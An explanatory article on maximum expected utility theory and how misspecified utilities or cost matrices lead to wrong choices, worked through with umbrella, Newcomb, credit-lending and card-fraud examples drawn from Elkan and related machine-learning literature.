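# Maximum expected utility and how poorly specified utilities make it choose wrongly

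## What the rule says and what its numbers mean

Maximum expected utility (MEU) is the standard rule in decision theory for choosing between acts whose results are uncertain. A person who follows it gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility, for how good that outcome would be. They then average the utilities of each act's possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability, and choose the act with the highest average. Daniel Bernoulli stated something close to the rule in 1738, during a debate about the value of gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern foundation in 1944, and Leonard Savage extended their work a decade later. Economists have used the rule to explain the demand for insurance, and Thoma's *Decision Theory* lists further applications to voting, court judgments and class differences in schooling.

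MEU takes the utilities as given. If they are wrong, the arithmetic can be flawless and the choice still bad.

### One decision from start to finish

An act is something the decision maker can do. A state is a way the world might be that lies outside their control. An outcome is what follows from doing a certain act in a certain state, and its description should include whatever the decision maker cares about. Given a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome, the expected utility of an act $a$ is

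$$EU(a)=\sum_{s}P(s\mid a)\,u(o_{a,s})$$

where $P(s\mid a)$ is the probability of state $s$ given that the decision maker does $a$, and $o_{a,s}$ is the outcome of doing $a$ in $s$.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to bring an umbrella on a long walk. The chance of rain is 0.6. Getting wet has utility 0, staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5, and staying dry without carrying one has utility 10.

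| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | 5 | 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave umbrella | 0 | 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

So the walker should take the umbrella. Now suppose the three utilities are 2, 4 and 8 instead. Wet is still worst and free hands still best, but taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. Ranking the outcomes correctly is therefore not enough to determine the right choice.

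The two sets of numbers lead to different choices because they place the middle outcome, carrying an umbrella, at different points between the worst outcome and the best. Only this relative position affects the decision. In the first set, carrying the umbrella is halfway up from the worst outcome to the best. In the second it is only a third of the way up, since (4 − 2)/(8 − 2) = 1/3. Leaving the umbrella gives a 0.4 chance of the best outcome and a 0.6 chance of the worst, so the umbrella is worth carrying exactly when its outcome is more than 0.4 of the way up.

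An umbrella has no influence on the weather, so here $P(s\mid a)$ equals $P(s)$. The two differ in the Newcomb problem, which Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. A predictor lets someone take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one holding 1,000 dollars. She has put a million dollars in the closed box if she predicted that the person would take it alone, and nothing in it otherwise. Suppose she is right 90% of the time whichever choice people make, and that utility is measured in dollars. Using $P(s\mid a)$, taking the closed box alone is worth 900,000 and taking both is worth 101,000. Using $P(s)$, which is the same for either act, taking both is worth 1,000 more whatever the value of $P(s)$. Evidential decision theorists defend the first calculation and causal decision theorists the second. They disagree about which probabilities to use but assign the same utilities.

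### Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem

To get a number like 5 for carrying an umbrella, von Neumann and Morgenstern would look at a person's preferences among lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each. They laid down four conditions, or axioms, for these preferences.

Completeness requires that, given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. Continuity requires that, for any three options ranked from best to worst, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Independence, the strongest of the four, requires that the part two lotteries share makes no difference to which one the person prefers. If they prefer A to B, they must also prefer "A with probability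 $p$, otherwise C" to "B with probability $p$, otherwise C", for any C and any $p$ above zero.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet all four conditions ranks lotteries by expected utility, for some utility function over the outcomes. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries this way meets the conditions. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) formalizes the proof in the proof assistant Lean 4, so a computer has checked every step. The construction assigns utility 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. The utility of any other outcome is the probability $\alpha$ at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability $\alpha$ and the worst otherwise. For example, if a walker thinks a dry but encumbered walk is exactly as good as an even chance between soaked and carefree,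 the encumbered walk has utility 0.5.

The axioms explain why averaging gives the right ranking. Independence lets us replace each outcome in a lottery with the equivalent gamble between best and worst, without making the lottery better or worse. Only two outcomes then remain, and the total chance of the best one is the probability-weighted average of the $\alpha$s, which is the expected utility. The axioms also imply that a bigger chance of the best outcome is preferable to a smaller one, so lotteries with higher expected utility rank higher. On this scale, an act's expected utility is the chance of the best outcome in a gamble between best and worst that is exactly as good as the act.

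People dispute the axioms. Continuity seems to fail for someone who insists that no odds could justify risking death for 10 dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* replies that the same person would probably cross a road to pick up a 10-dollar bill. Completeness is harder to defend when the options are very different, such as teaching two more people to read and having two more people live to sixty. The money-pump argument supports transitivity. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A should pay a penny for each swap around the circle and end up where they started, three pence poorer. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that this simple version fails, because a person who saw all the offers coming would stop partway round. But a rearranged series of offers still leads that person to a certain, avoidable loss of a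 penny.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as known, as they are for a roulette wheel. But a mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit must judge the chance of good weather herself. Savage showed that probabilities, like utilities, can be inferred from preferences. If someone would rather receive a prize if event E happens than receive the same prize if event F happens, they consider E more likely. Savage's axioms apply to preferences among acts, and he treated an act as an assignment of an outcome to each state. From preferences that obey the axioms, he derived a single probability function and a utility function such that the person prefers acts with higher expected utility.

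Savage's result requires preferences over a vast range of acts, including "constant" acts that produce the same outcome in every state. Duncan Luce and Patrick Suppes objected that some of these are absurd, because no act could bring bliss to everyone even in the states where a meteor wipes out humanity. *Decision Theory* (Bradley 2014) stresses that Savage also required states to be causally independent of what the agent does, and an outcome to be equally desirable whichever state it occurs in. A decision table has to meet both of these conditions before anyone can safely fill it in with one set of probabilities for the states and a grid of utilities.

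### Why the scale is partly arbitrary

Setting the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0 was a convention. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok to Amsterdam for a holiday, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok must have utility 4, which is again three quarters of the way from the worst outcome to the best. Each utility on the second scale is four times the corresponding utility on the first, plus one.

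A change of this kind, $v=\alpha u+\beta$ with $\alpha$ positive, is a positive affine transformation. It never alters a choice under MEU, because the probabilities sum to one and so

$$\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,\bigl(\alpha u(o_{a,s})+\beta\bigr)=\alpha\,EU(a)+\beta .$$

Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant does the same to every act's expected utility, so the ranking of acts doesn't change. Conversely, the theorem shows that if two utility functions represent the same preferences over lotteries, one must be a positive affine transformation of the other. Once someone picks values for the best and worst outcomes, the person's indifference probabilities determine the utilities of all the other outcomes.

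Zero therefore has no special meaning on a utility scale, and neither does the claim that one outcome is twice as good as another. Ratios of differences between utilities do have meaning, and they determined the umbrella decision. One person's utilities can't be directly compared with another's, since each scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit. The constant $\beta$ also has to be the same for every outcome. Adding 3 only to the utilities of one act's outcomes changes the decision problem and can reverse the choice, which is an easy mistake to make when filling in a table of costs.

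### Loss and regret

Statisticians and engineers more often work with a loss function or cost function, which gives each outcome a number, with lower numbers being better. If the loss is a constant minus the utility, minimising expected loss leads to the same choice as MEU. In the umbrella example, let the loss be 10 minus the utility. Taking the umbrella then has an expected loss of 5, and leaving it has an expected loss of 6.

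*Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) defines the regret of an act in a state as the best utility any available act could achieve in that state, minus the act's own utility there. Leaving the umbrella has a regret of 5 − 0 = 5 if it rains, and taking it has a regret of 10 − 5 = 5 if it stays dry. The other two regrets are zero.

| | Expected utility | Expected loss | Expected regret |
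|---|---|---|---|
| Take umbrella | 5 | 5 | 0.4 × 5 = 2 |
| Leave umbrella | 4 | 6 | 0.6 × 5 = 3 |

Taking the umbrella wins by exactly 1 in every column. This is no accident. Writing $m(s)$ for the best utility available in state $s$, the expected regret of an act is

$$\sum_s P(s)\,\bigl(m(s)-u(o_{a,s})\bigr)=\sum_s P(s)\,m(s)-EU(a).$$

The first term on the right (7 in the example) is the same for every act, so the act with the lowest expected regret has the highest expected utility.

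The derivation uses $P(s)$, so it fails if the probabilities depend on the act. In the Newcomb problem, taking only the closed box has a regret of 1,000 in both states, and taking both boxes has none. Taking both boxes therefore minimises expected regret whatever the probabilities, even though taking only the closed box had a much higher expected utility in the evidential calculation.

Minimising *expected* regret is quite different from minimising the *worst* regret, a rule known as minimax regret that needs no probabilities. In Halpern and Leung's example, a delivery robot has fallen down some stairs with 1,000 cupcakes, and either one or ten of them are broken. Carrying on with the delivery has utility 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Going back for more has utility 0 either way. Opening the box to check has utility 5,001 or −4,999. The worst regret is 4,999 from checking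 and 10,000 from either alternative, so minimax regret favours checking. Adding a fourth act that doubles the stakes of carrying on, with utility 20,000 or −20,000, raises the worst regret from checking to 14,999. The worst regret from carrying on stays at 10,000, so minimax regret now favours carrying on, although the original three acts have not changed. With one fixed set of probabilities, minimising expected regret always ranks the old acts in the same order, because any increase in expected regret from adding a new act is the same for each of them.

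### Utility as a summary and utility as an input

The theorems start from preferences. A walker prefers certain gambles to others, and her utility function is a compact record of those preferences. Taking the umbrella has a higher expected utility because she would rather take it, so the higher number doesn't explain her choice. According to Okasha's *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2016), economists usually read decision theory this way, whereas philosophers usually regard utilities as psychologically real. Okasha argues that the philosophers' reading is better for describing people and that the economists' reading is indispensable for advising them. The theorems don't settle which reading is right. They establish that we can represent a person with consistent preferences as maximising expected utility, but several critics have pointed out that we can also represent the same person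 in other ways.

In this first use, a mistaken utility function misdescribes a person's preferences. An observer who assigns the walker's middle outcome a utility of 1/3, when her preferences fit 1/2, may predict that she will leave the umbrella behind. She will still take it, since the observer's error doesn't change her preferences.

In engineering and public policy, the numbers usually come first and the choice follows from them. A programmer writes a loss function for a controller, or a ministry assigns values to travel time, noise, pollution and house prices to decide whether to build a road (one of Bradley's examples). The specified utility, which is the function someone wrote down and maximised, can then differ from the intended utility, which is the function that would express what the decision maker wants. A misspecification is any difference between the two that can change a choice.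 A positive affine transformation changes the numbers but cannot change a choice, so it is not a misspecification.

The umbrella example shows the effect of such an error. Suppose the walker's intended utilities are 2, 4 and 8, but a friend who packs her bag writes down 0, 5 and 10. The order is right, but the middle value is too high relative to the other two. The friend therefore packs the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 1/2, while the walker would want it only above 2/3. When the chance is 0.3 or 0.9, both functions lead to the same choice, so the error does no harm. When it is 0.6, the friend packs the umbrella, which gives the walker an expected utility of 4 on her own scale, and leaving it behind would have given her 4.4. She loses the most, almost 1, when the chance of rain is just over 1/2. The harm from a misspecified utility function thus depends on the probabilities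 and the available acts as well as the size of the error, so a function that has led to good choices for years may lead to bad ones when circumstances change.

Intended utility is an idealisation. A person who has never compared a quieter street with a shorter commute may have no settled exchange rate between them, and then there is no exact intended utility to discover. A specified utility can still be plainly wrong. A ministry that leaves noise out altogether has got the residents' interests wrong, whatever the precise value of quiet may be.

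### When the results are bad

If people maximise expected utility and regularly end up with something they did not want, the fault may lie in the utilities they specified rather than in the rule.

A single bad result is no evidence that a choice was wrong. The walker who takes an umbrella at a 0.6 chance of rain will carry it for nothing on four walks in ten, and her choice was still right. A long run of bad results is more interesting, because one traditional argument for MEU relies on long-run averages. Suppose a bet on a fair coin costs 40 pence and pays a pound on heads. The average gain is 10 pence a bet, and by the law of large numbers someone who keeps accepting the bet will almost certainly see an average gain close to that. Schwarz notes that the argument extends to varied decisions, provided that the states are independent and the stakes not too extreme. The argument has well-known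 limits. Nobody chooses a career or a spouse often enough for averages to settle down, one course of antibiotics affects whether the next will work, and even in a long run an average close to the expected gain is only very probable, not guaranteed.

Even where the argument succeeds, it shows only that MEU will produce a high total of whatever the utility function measures. If the function is wrong, the errors add up over repeated choices as reliably as the gains would have. The friend who packs the umbrella on a hundred walks, each with a 0.6 chance of rain, will on average leave the walker 40 units worse off by her intended utility, while maximising the specified one every time. The main reply to the objection is therefore that MEU is only as good as its inputs, and that persistent bad results in favourable conditions are a reason to check the probabilities and utilities before rejecting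 the averaging.

Mark Machina's example, which Schwarz discusses, illustrates this reply. A mother has one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a coin for it than hand it to either child. If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat", her preference contradicts MEU, because the toss's expected utility is the average of the two outcomes' utilities, and an average cannot exceed both. But she also cares about fairness, which these outcomes leave out. The contradiction disappears once the outcomes distinguish a treat won by a fair toss from one handed over without a toss. *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* similarly argues that expected utility may only appear to fail for choices about money, because describing outcomes in money alone leaves out the sense of loss at learning that another choice would have paid better.

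This reply could excuse any behaviour, because if we may always add another feature to the outcomes, any behaviour maximises the expected value of something. Thoma gives the example of a person whose preferences go in a circle from A to B to C and back to A. If we relabel the second A as "A when compared with C", the preferences are no longer circular. The philosopher John Broome proposed to prevent such relabelling by treating it as irrational to prefer one outcome to another when the difference between them is trivial. Schwarz is less worried. He argues that we usually have independent evidence about what people want (players at a world chess championship want to win), and that the rule has testable consequences once we add that evidence. But he concedes that if outcomes can include facts such as "nobody used a chance process", some of the lotteries that von Neumann and Morgenstern relied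 on become logically impossible, and their way of measuring utility no longer works.

The worry has less force when the utility function is written down, because anyone can work out what its numbers imply before acting and compare that with what the decision maker says about other cases. Blaming a bad result on misspecified utilities defends MEU only if an independent check of this kind supports the claim. If the only evidence of misspecification is that someone disliked the result, the defence fails, since the same excuse would save any rule.

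Some critics reject the averaging itself, and better utilities would not satisfy them. The classic case is due to the economist Maurice Allais. In a draw from 100 tickets, many people prefer a sure 2,400 dollars to a lottery in which one ticket pays nothing, 33 pay 2,500 and 66 pay 2,400. When those last 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, the same people switch to the riskier choice. Under MEU, the first preference requires that

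$$0.34\,u(2400)>0.33\,u(2500)+0.01\,u(0)$$

and the second requires the opposite, so no utilities for the three prizes will fit. One can redescribe the outcomes here too, for instance by counting the frustration of missing a near-certain prize. Others prefer to change the rule. Prospect theory and rank-dependent utility, both of which Li mentions, drop the assumption that outcomes count in strict proportion to their probabilities. Maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler axiomatised, replaces the single probability function with a set of them and ranks each act by its worst expected utility across the set. The dispute between these theories and MEU would remain even if everyone agreed on the utility of every outcome.

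## Cost tables and the baseline they are measured from

Designers of automatic decision systems often have to supply four numbers, in a table with a row for each of two acts and a column for each of two states. Machine-learning researchers call this table a cost matrix. It is a specified utility function with the sign reversed, and even one this small can contain several kinds of error.

Take a bank that can approve or deny a loan to someone who would either repay or default. A repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit of money, a default loses it 5, and a denial leaves its assets as they were. Writing losses as positive costs and gains as negative ones, the table is:

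| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | −1 | 5 |
| Deny | 0 | 0 |

### Where the decision switches

A classifier is a program that estimates how probable each state is in a given case. Let $p$ be its estimate that this applicant would default. Write $c_{ij}$ for the cost of acting as if $i$ were true when $j$ is true, with 0 standing for repayment and 1 for default. Then $c_{10}$ is the cost of denying someone who would have repaid (a false positive), and $c_{01}$ is the cost of approving someone who defaults (a false negative). Denying has the lower expected cost when

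$$(1-p)\,c_{10}+p\,c_{11}<(1-p)\,c_{00}+p\,c_{01}.$$

Collecting the terms for each state gives $(1-p)(c_{10}-c_{00})<p\,(c_{01}-c_{11})$. Each bracket is the extra cost of the wrong act over the right one in a single state. The two sides are equal at the threshold

$$p^*=\frac{c_{10}-c_{00}}{(c_{10}-c_{00})+(c_{01}-c_{11})}.$$

If the bank gains 1 unit when a loan is repaid and loses 5 when the borrower defaults, it should approve applicants whose chance of default is below 1/(1 + 5), or 1/6. An applicant with a 10% chance of default brings an expected gain of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the bank should approve the loan. At 20%, the expected result is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, so the bank should deny the loan even though the applicant will probably repay. A program that only minimizes the number of mistakes would approve anyone whose chance of default is below 1/2.

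The formula is standard in machine learning, and the usual reference is Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Medicine had an earlier version, which *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) credits to Pauker and Kassirer.

Elkan requires a table to meet two "reasonableness" conditions, $c_{10}>c_{00}$ and $c_{01}>c_{11}$, so that the wrong act costs more than the right one in each state. Suppose a clerk forgets the minus sign and enters the profit on a good loan as a cost of 1, which violates the first condition. Approving now looks worse than denying whether or not the applicant would repay, so the bank denies everyone. If only the second condition fails, the bank approves everyone. Elkan leaves the case where both fail to the reader. There is still a threshold in that case, but the acts swap sides, so the bank denies its safest applicants and lends to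 its riskiest. With more than two acts, the same reasoning rules out any act that costs at least as much as some other act in every state.

If a system always gives the same answer, its owner should check the signs in the cost table, but the table may be correct. Ling and Sheng (2008) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that if one case in a hundred is positive and all errors have the same cost, predicting "negative" every time is often right.

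### Which changes matter

Most errors in a cost table are harder to spot than a missing minus sign. Whether they do any harm depends on which entries they change. Here are five changes to the bank's table, with the threshold that results from each.

| Change | Threshold for denying |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four entries by 1,000 | 1/6 |
| Add 10 to all four entries | 1/6 |
| Add 1 to both entries in the "would repay" column | 1/6 |
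| Add 0.5 to both entries in the "deny" row | 1/4 |
| Double both entries in the "would default" column | 1/11 |

The first two are positive affine transformations, which never change a choice. The column shift is not, because it changes the costs in only one state, but it doesn't change the choice either. The bank pays the extra 1 in the "would repay" state whichever act it chooses, so each act's expected cost rises by the same $1-p$. This argument works only if the probability of repayment is the same for both acts.

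A row shift, which adds the same amount to every cost of one action, can change the decision. Adding $k$ to the cost of denying raises the default probability above which the bank denies a loan by $k$ divided by the sum of the two bracketed cost differences, here 0.5/6. If each denial does cost the bank an extra 0.5, the new threshold is correct. If an accountant has charged the loan officer's salary to denials alone, when the bank pays it either way, the threshold is too high and the bank will approve loans that lose money.

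Doubling the costs in one state's column has the same effect as doubling the odds of that state. Ling and Sheng make this point when they call costs and prior probabilities interchangeable. A wrong cost can therefore produce the same bad decisions as a wrong probability, and nobody can tell from the decisions alone which one was wrong.

Elkan scales and shifts the whole table to reduce its four numbers to two, then observes that the threshold depends on only one. Column shifts explain why, since subtracting a constant from a single column removes the other number. Ling and Sheng use such shifts to turn any table into one with zeros for both correct decisions, and they note that their result is stronger than Elkan's.

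### The German credit matrix

Elkan's best-known example of a bad cost table is still in use. It accompanies a dataset of 1,000 German loans, 700 good and 300 bad, published as part of the Statlog research project.

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0 | 5 |
| Deny | 1 | 0 |

The only explanation of the numbers in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which hosts the data, is that it is worse to class a bad customer as good than the reverse. Elkan objects that the two entries for denial differ. A bank that refuses a loan has the same cash afterwards whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so he argues that the two entries must be equal in any economically reasonable table. He thinks the error comes from measuring opportunity costs, which are missed benefits, against different baselines. The table mixes money the bank has lost (the 5) with money it never had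 (the 1).

He supports the charge with some accounting. Suppose the bank has one customer of each of the four types. It earns 1 from one customer, loses 5 on another and breaks even on the other two, for a net change of −4. Now suppose it has four customers who all receive loans and repay them, for a net change of +4. The bank is 8 better off in the second case, and any method of accounting should give that difference. But the matrix gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

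The arithmetic is right, but the matrix still leads to the right decision on every applicant. It is the bank's original table with 1 added to the "would repay" column, which makes it the regret table of the original. If an applicant would repay, the bank's best outcome is to earn 1, so denying falls short by 1. If an applicant would default, its best outcome is to break even, so approving falls short by 5. Minimising expected regret and maximising expected utility lead to the same choice, so the bank should deny at a default probability of 1/6 or more under either table. The matrix also satisfies both of Elkan's own reasonableness conditions.

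The missing 2 is the difference between the most the bank could have earned from each group, which regret leaves out. The mixed group contains two people who would repay, so the bank could have earned at most 2 from it, compared with 4 from the four good customers. In *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers*, Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues (2025) write the total cost of a set of decisions as the cost of the errors plus the minimum cost that perfect decisions would have incurred. For Elkan's two groups, the minimum costs are −2 and −4. Adding these to the error costs of 6 and 0 gives total costs of 4 and −4, which differ by the correct 8.

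The matrix is safe for deciding on an applicant and for comparing two lending policies on the same applicants, but it fails when the applicants differ. Suppose one branch has 50 good and 50 bad applicants and sorts them perfectly, while another has 95 good and 5 bad and approves them all. The matrix assigns costs of 0 and 25, so the first branch looks better, but in money it earned 50 and the second earned 95 − 25 = 70. A head office using the matrix to decide where to expand would pick the wrong branch. Under the matrix, an advertising campaign that replaces applicants who would default with applicants who would repay also has no value, provided that the bank classifies both correctly. In both decisions the act changes the probability of repayment, so a column shift is no longer harmless.

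Totals can mislead even when nobody is comparing portfolios. In scikit-learn's tutorial *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a classifier with a threshold of 1/2 scores −232 on the German data. Choosing the threshold to suit the matrix raises the score to −134, which the tutorial describes as an improvement by almost a factor of 2. That ratio depends entirely on which outcomes the matrix scores as zero. The test set, a quarter of the data, has 175 good applicants and 75 bad ones, and perfect lending would have earned 175. The first classifier therefore lost 57 (175 − 232), which is worse than denying everyone, while the second made a profit of 41 (175 − 134).

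The same tutorial cites Elkan's formula but gives the theoretical threshold as 1/5, when the formula yields 1/6. The costs are in the ratio of one to five, so the bank should switch when the *odds* of default are one to five, which is a probability of 1/6. The error does no harm in the tutorial, which finds its threshold by trial. A bank that adopted 1/5 would approve some applicants with an expected loss of up to 0.2 each. For individual decisions, that is a bigger mistake than the one Elkan complained about. The tutorial for mlr, a library for the programming language R, mentions Elkan's objection but still uses the matrix, which is reasonable for choosing a threshold.

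### Baseline errors that do change decisions

*The foundations of cost-sensitive causal classification* (Verbeke, Olaya and colleagues, 2020) describes how analysts adapt a cost table to their chosen baseline. If both correct decisions are set to zero, the table measures performance against a perfect classifier. If one row is all zeros, it measures performance against always taking that act, as the bank's original table does with "deny everyone". Switching between these baselines means shifting both entries in a column by the same amount, and problems arise when an analyst shifts only one.

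Double counting is the most common way to do this. Suppose the bank enters a gain of 1 for approving a good customer and also, to account for opportunity cost, a loss of 1 for denying one. Each entry is defensible alone, but together they make the gap in the "would repay" column 2, when the bank has only 1 at stake. This raises the threshold from 1/6 to 2/7, so the bank lends to people with a 25% chance of default, at an expected loss of half a unit each. Verbeke and colleagues warn against counting a missed benefit as part of an error's cost. Their warning applies when the benefit also appears in its own cell, but the German matrix counts it only once.

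One remedy is to record in the table what each outcome actually brings, without adjusting it for a baseline. The analyst then calculates the profit of the classifier and of an explicitly chosen baseline policy, and subtracts the baseline's profit from the classifier's. Elkan similarly prefers to record benefits rather than costs because benefits have a natural zero, the agent's position before it decides.

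Adding a third act can introduce another mistake. Suppose the bank can pay 0.2 for a credit check that reveals whether an applicant would repay. In money, checking costs −0.8 if they would (the fee less the profit) and 0.2 if they would not. As regret, it costs 0.2 in both states. If an analyst copies the money figures into the German matrix, checking an applicant with a 1% chance of default has an expected cost of −0.79, against 0.05 for approving them outright, so the bank would pay for the check. On a consistent table, whether all money or all regret, approving this applicant outright is better by 0.15. A check is worth its fee only when the chance of default is between 4% and 80%.

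Mixed units rescale part of a table. If the bank stands to gain 1,000 euros or lose 5,000, and someone enters the loss in thousands, the threshold becomes 1000/1005 and the bank lends to nearly everybody. An error that large gets noticed, but a subtler one can arise when a score uses rates in place of counts. *A novel three-step approach to forecast firm-specific technology convergence opportunity* (2026) evaluates predictions about which technologies will combine by adding the false positive rate to $\theta$ times the false negative rate, where $\theta$ is the ratio of the two error costs. Each rate divides the errors by the number of cases in that state, so each error in a rare state counts for more. If one case in ten is positive, a $\theta$ of 5 weights each false negative 45 times as heavily as each false positive, and the best threshold for the score is 1/46 instead of the 1/6 that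 a 5-to-1 cost ratio implies. A firm could allow for this when it picks $\theta$, but if it used its managers' estimate of how much worse a missed opportunity is than a false alarm without adjusting it, it would get far more false alarms than it wanted.

Sampling can cause the same problem by distorting the probabilities. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the German Credit dataset, records that the loans date from 1973 to 1975 and that the sample heavily overrepresents bad ones. A classifier trained on these data will overestimate the risk of default among ordinary applicants. If the true default rate were 5% instead of the sample's 30%, an applicant to whom the classifier assigned a 1/6 chance of default would have about a 2.4% chance. Elkan's paper includes a formula for correcting probabilities when the base rate changes, and a bank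 would need to apply it before using any threshold from this table.

### Costs that vary from case to case

A single table assumes that all false positives cost the same and all false negatives cost the same. For card payments this is plainly untrue. Elkan gives a table of benefits in dollars for a payment of size $x$:

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 20 | −20 |
| Approve | −$x$ | 0.02$x$ |

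The bank bears the cost of fraud, so it loses the whole amount when it approves a fraudulent payment. Refusing a legitimate payment annoys a customer, while refusing a fraudulent one has some benefit because it may prevent further fraud and help catch a criminal. The value of each action should therefore depend on whether the payment is fraudulent. *Minimum Viable Model Estimates for Machine Learning Projects* (2021) draws from Elkan the general rule that the entries for taking no action should be identical, but that rule can't hold here, because taking no action lets the payment through, which costs far more when the payment is fraudulent. The entries for denying a loan are equal because the bank neither learns what the applicant would have done nor suffers from it.

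Refusing Elkan's payment is best when the probability of fraud is at least

$$p^*(x)=\frac{20+0.02x}{40+1.02x}.$$

This threshold falls from nearly 1/2 for tiny payments to about 2% for enormous ones. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) uses a simpler table. Investigating any payment has the same fixed cost, while ignoring one costs nothing if it is legitimate and its full amount if it is fraudulent. The threshold is then the fixed cost divided by the payment amount. With a fixed cost of 10 euros, a 1,000-euro payment with a 10% chance of fraud is well worth investigating, because ignoring it has an expected loss of 100 euros.

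Two software tutorials apply versions of Elkan's table to the same set of 284,807 real card payments. The scikit-learn tutorial assigns +50 euros to refusing a fraud and −5 euros to refusing a legitimate payment. Probabl's *Cost-sensitive learning to optimize business metrics* assigns 0 and −10 euros to the same outcomes, and adds an extra loss of 20 euros for each fraud accepted. These figures are educated guesses, and they make a large difference for small payments.

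| Threshold for refusing or investigating | Payment of 10 | Payment of 100 | Payment of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elkan (dollars) | 40% | 15% | 3.8% |
| Probabl (euros) | 25% | 9.1% | 2.9% |
| scikit-learn (euros) | 8.0% | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| Höppner and colleagues, fixed cost 10 (euros) | 100% | 10% | 1.0% |

The threshold for refusing a large payment depends mainly on the amount, which the bank knows, while the threshold for a small one depends mostly on assumptions about annoyed customers. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Cost-sensitive learning* lists other items that are hard to price, including later fraud on the same card, useless investigations and damage to the company's reputation. An analyst could easily count later fraud twice by adding it to the cost of approving a fraudulent payment, because Elkan's 20-dollar benefit for refusing one already includes preventing later fraud.

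Probabl's tutorial gives an example of how much a decision rule can gain by accounting for differences between cases. On a test set of about 142,000 payments, accepting everything earns 216,525 euros and perfect knowledge would earn 251,032. A single threshold of 19%, the average of the thresholds that Elkan's formula recommends, earns 236,756. Using the formula's threshold for each payment earns 237,032, less than the 238,123 from a single threshold of 3% found by trial. Correcting the classifier's probabilities raises the case-by-case earnings to 238,588, more than either single threshold earns. The test set contains only 246 frauds, so a few of them could account for gaps this small. Still, the formula takes both the probabilities and the costs as given. Zadrozny and Elkan (2001), in *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities are Both Unknown*, estimate both for each case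 and warn that the two are generally not independent.

*Cost-Sensitive Stacking* (2023) makes similar refinements for the German loans. It sets the loss on a default at 75% of the credit line and the main cost of refusing a good customer at the year's interest. With these figures, the original ratio of 5 to 1 fits a loan only if the interest is 15% of the credit line. The paper also adds the average expected loss and profit across the training sample to the cost of refusing a good customer. If this addition stands for lending the same money to someone else, it belongs in the entry for refusing a bad customer too, since the bank has the money to lend in either case. Elkan's test of comparing the two denial entries is useful here, even though the matrix he applied it to turned out to give the right decisions.

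### Where the numbers come from

Many designers never write a cost table, but their choice of performance measure implies one. Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, weights all errors equally. Lombardo and colleagues give an example with 20 positive and 80 negative cases, in which a false negative costs 9 and a false positive costs 1. A classifier that always predicts "negative" is 80% accurate, but its 20 false negatives cost 180. Another classifier makes 5 false negatives and 30 false positives, so it is only 65% accurate, but its errors cost 75. They propose a weighted accuracy that ranks classifiers by total cost when each type of error costs the same in every case. The two classifiers score about 30% and 71% on this measure. They concede that the costs are often hard to estimate.

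When nobody knows the costs, people often derive them from how rare each class is, although rarity doesn't indicate how much harm an error does. Ling and Sheng describe the practice of setting the ratio of false-negative to false-positive costs equal to the ratio of negative to positive cases. The threshold then equals the share of positives, so the system flags every case that is riskier than average. Of the card payments, 0.17% are fraudulent, so missing a fraud would count as 578 times worse than refusing a good customer, whether the payment was for 2 euros or 2,000.

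For two classes, *CORTEX* (2025), which presents a method for extracting readable rules from data, assigns a cost of 0 to correct decisions and 1 to an error on the common class, and lets the user tune the cost of an error on the rare class. But the user must tune that cost against some other score, so the value judgement moves into the choice of score. The number of possible errors grows roughly with the square of the number of classes, and the paper calls tuning all their costs intractable and writing them by hand "tricky", partly because of the reasonableness conditions.

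The remaining option is to ask people who know the business, as Probabl recommends, and their answers will vary from one business to another. *Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a set of lecture slides from SLDS LMU, illustrates lending with costs of 1,000 for a default and 10 for turning away a good customer. With those costs, a bank should refuse a loan when the probability of default exceeds 1/101, compared with 1/6 under the German matrix. Both thresholds could be right for some loan, but a bank that used either table without checking it against its own margins could refuse or approve the wrong loans.

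*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) gives every example its own costs and scores classifiers by a normalised excess cost, equivalent to normalised regret, on image, text, tabular and synthetic data. The scores were significantly lower than the ordinary error rates, which suggests that the classifiers erred mostly on examples where a mistake matters little. An error rate counts every mistake equally, so a designer who relied on it would have thought the classifiers worse than they were.

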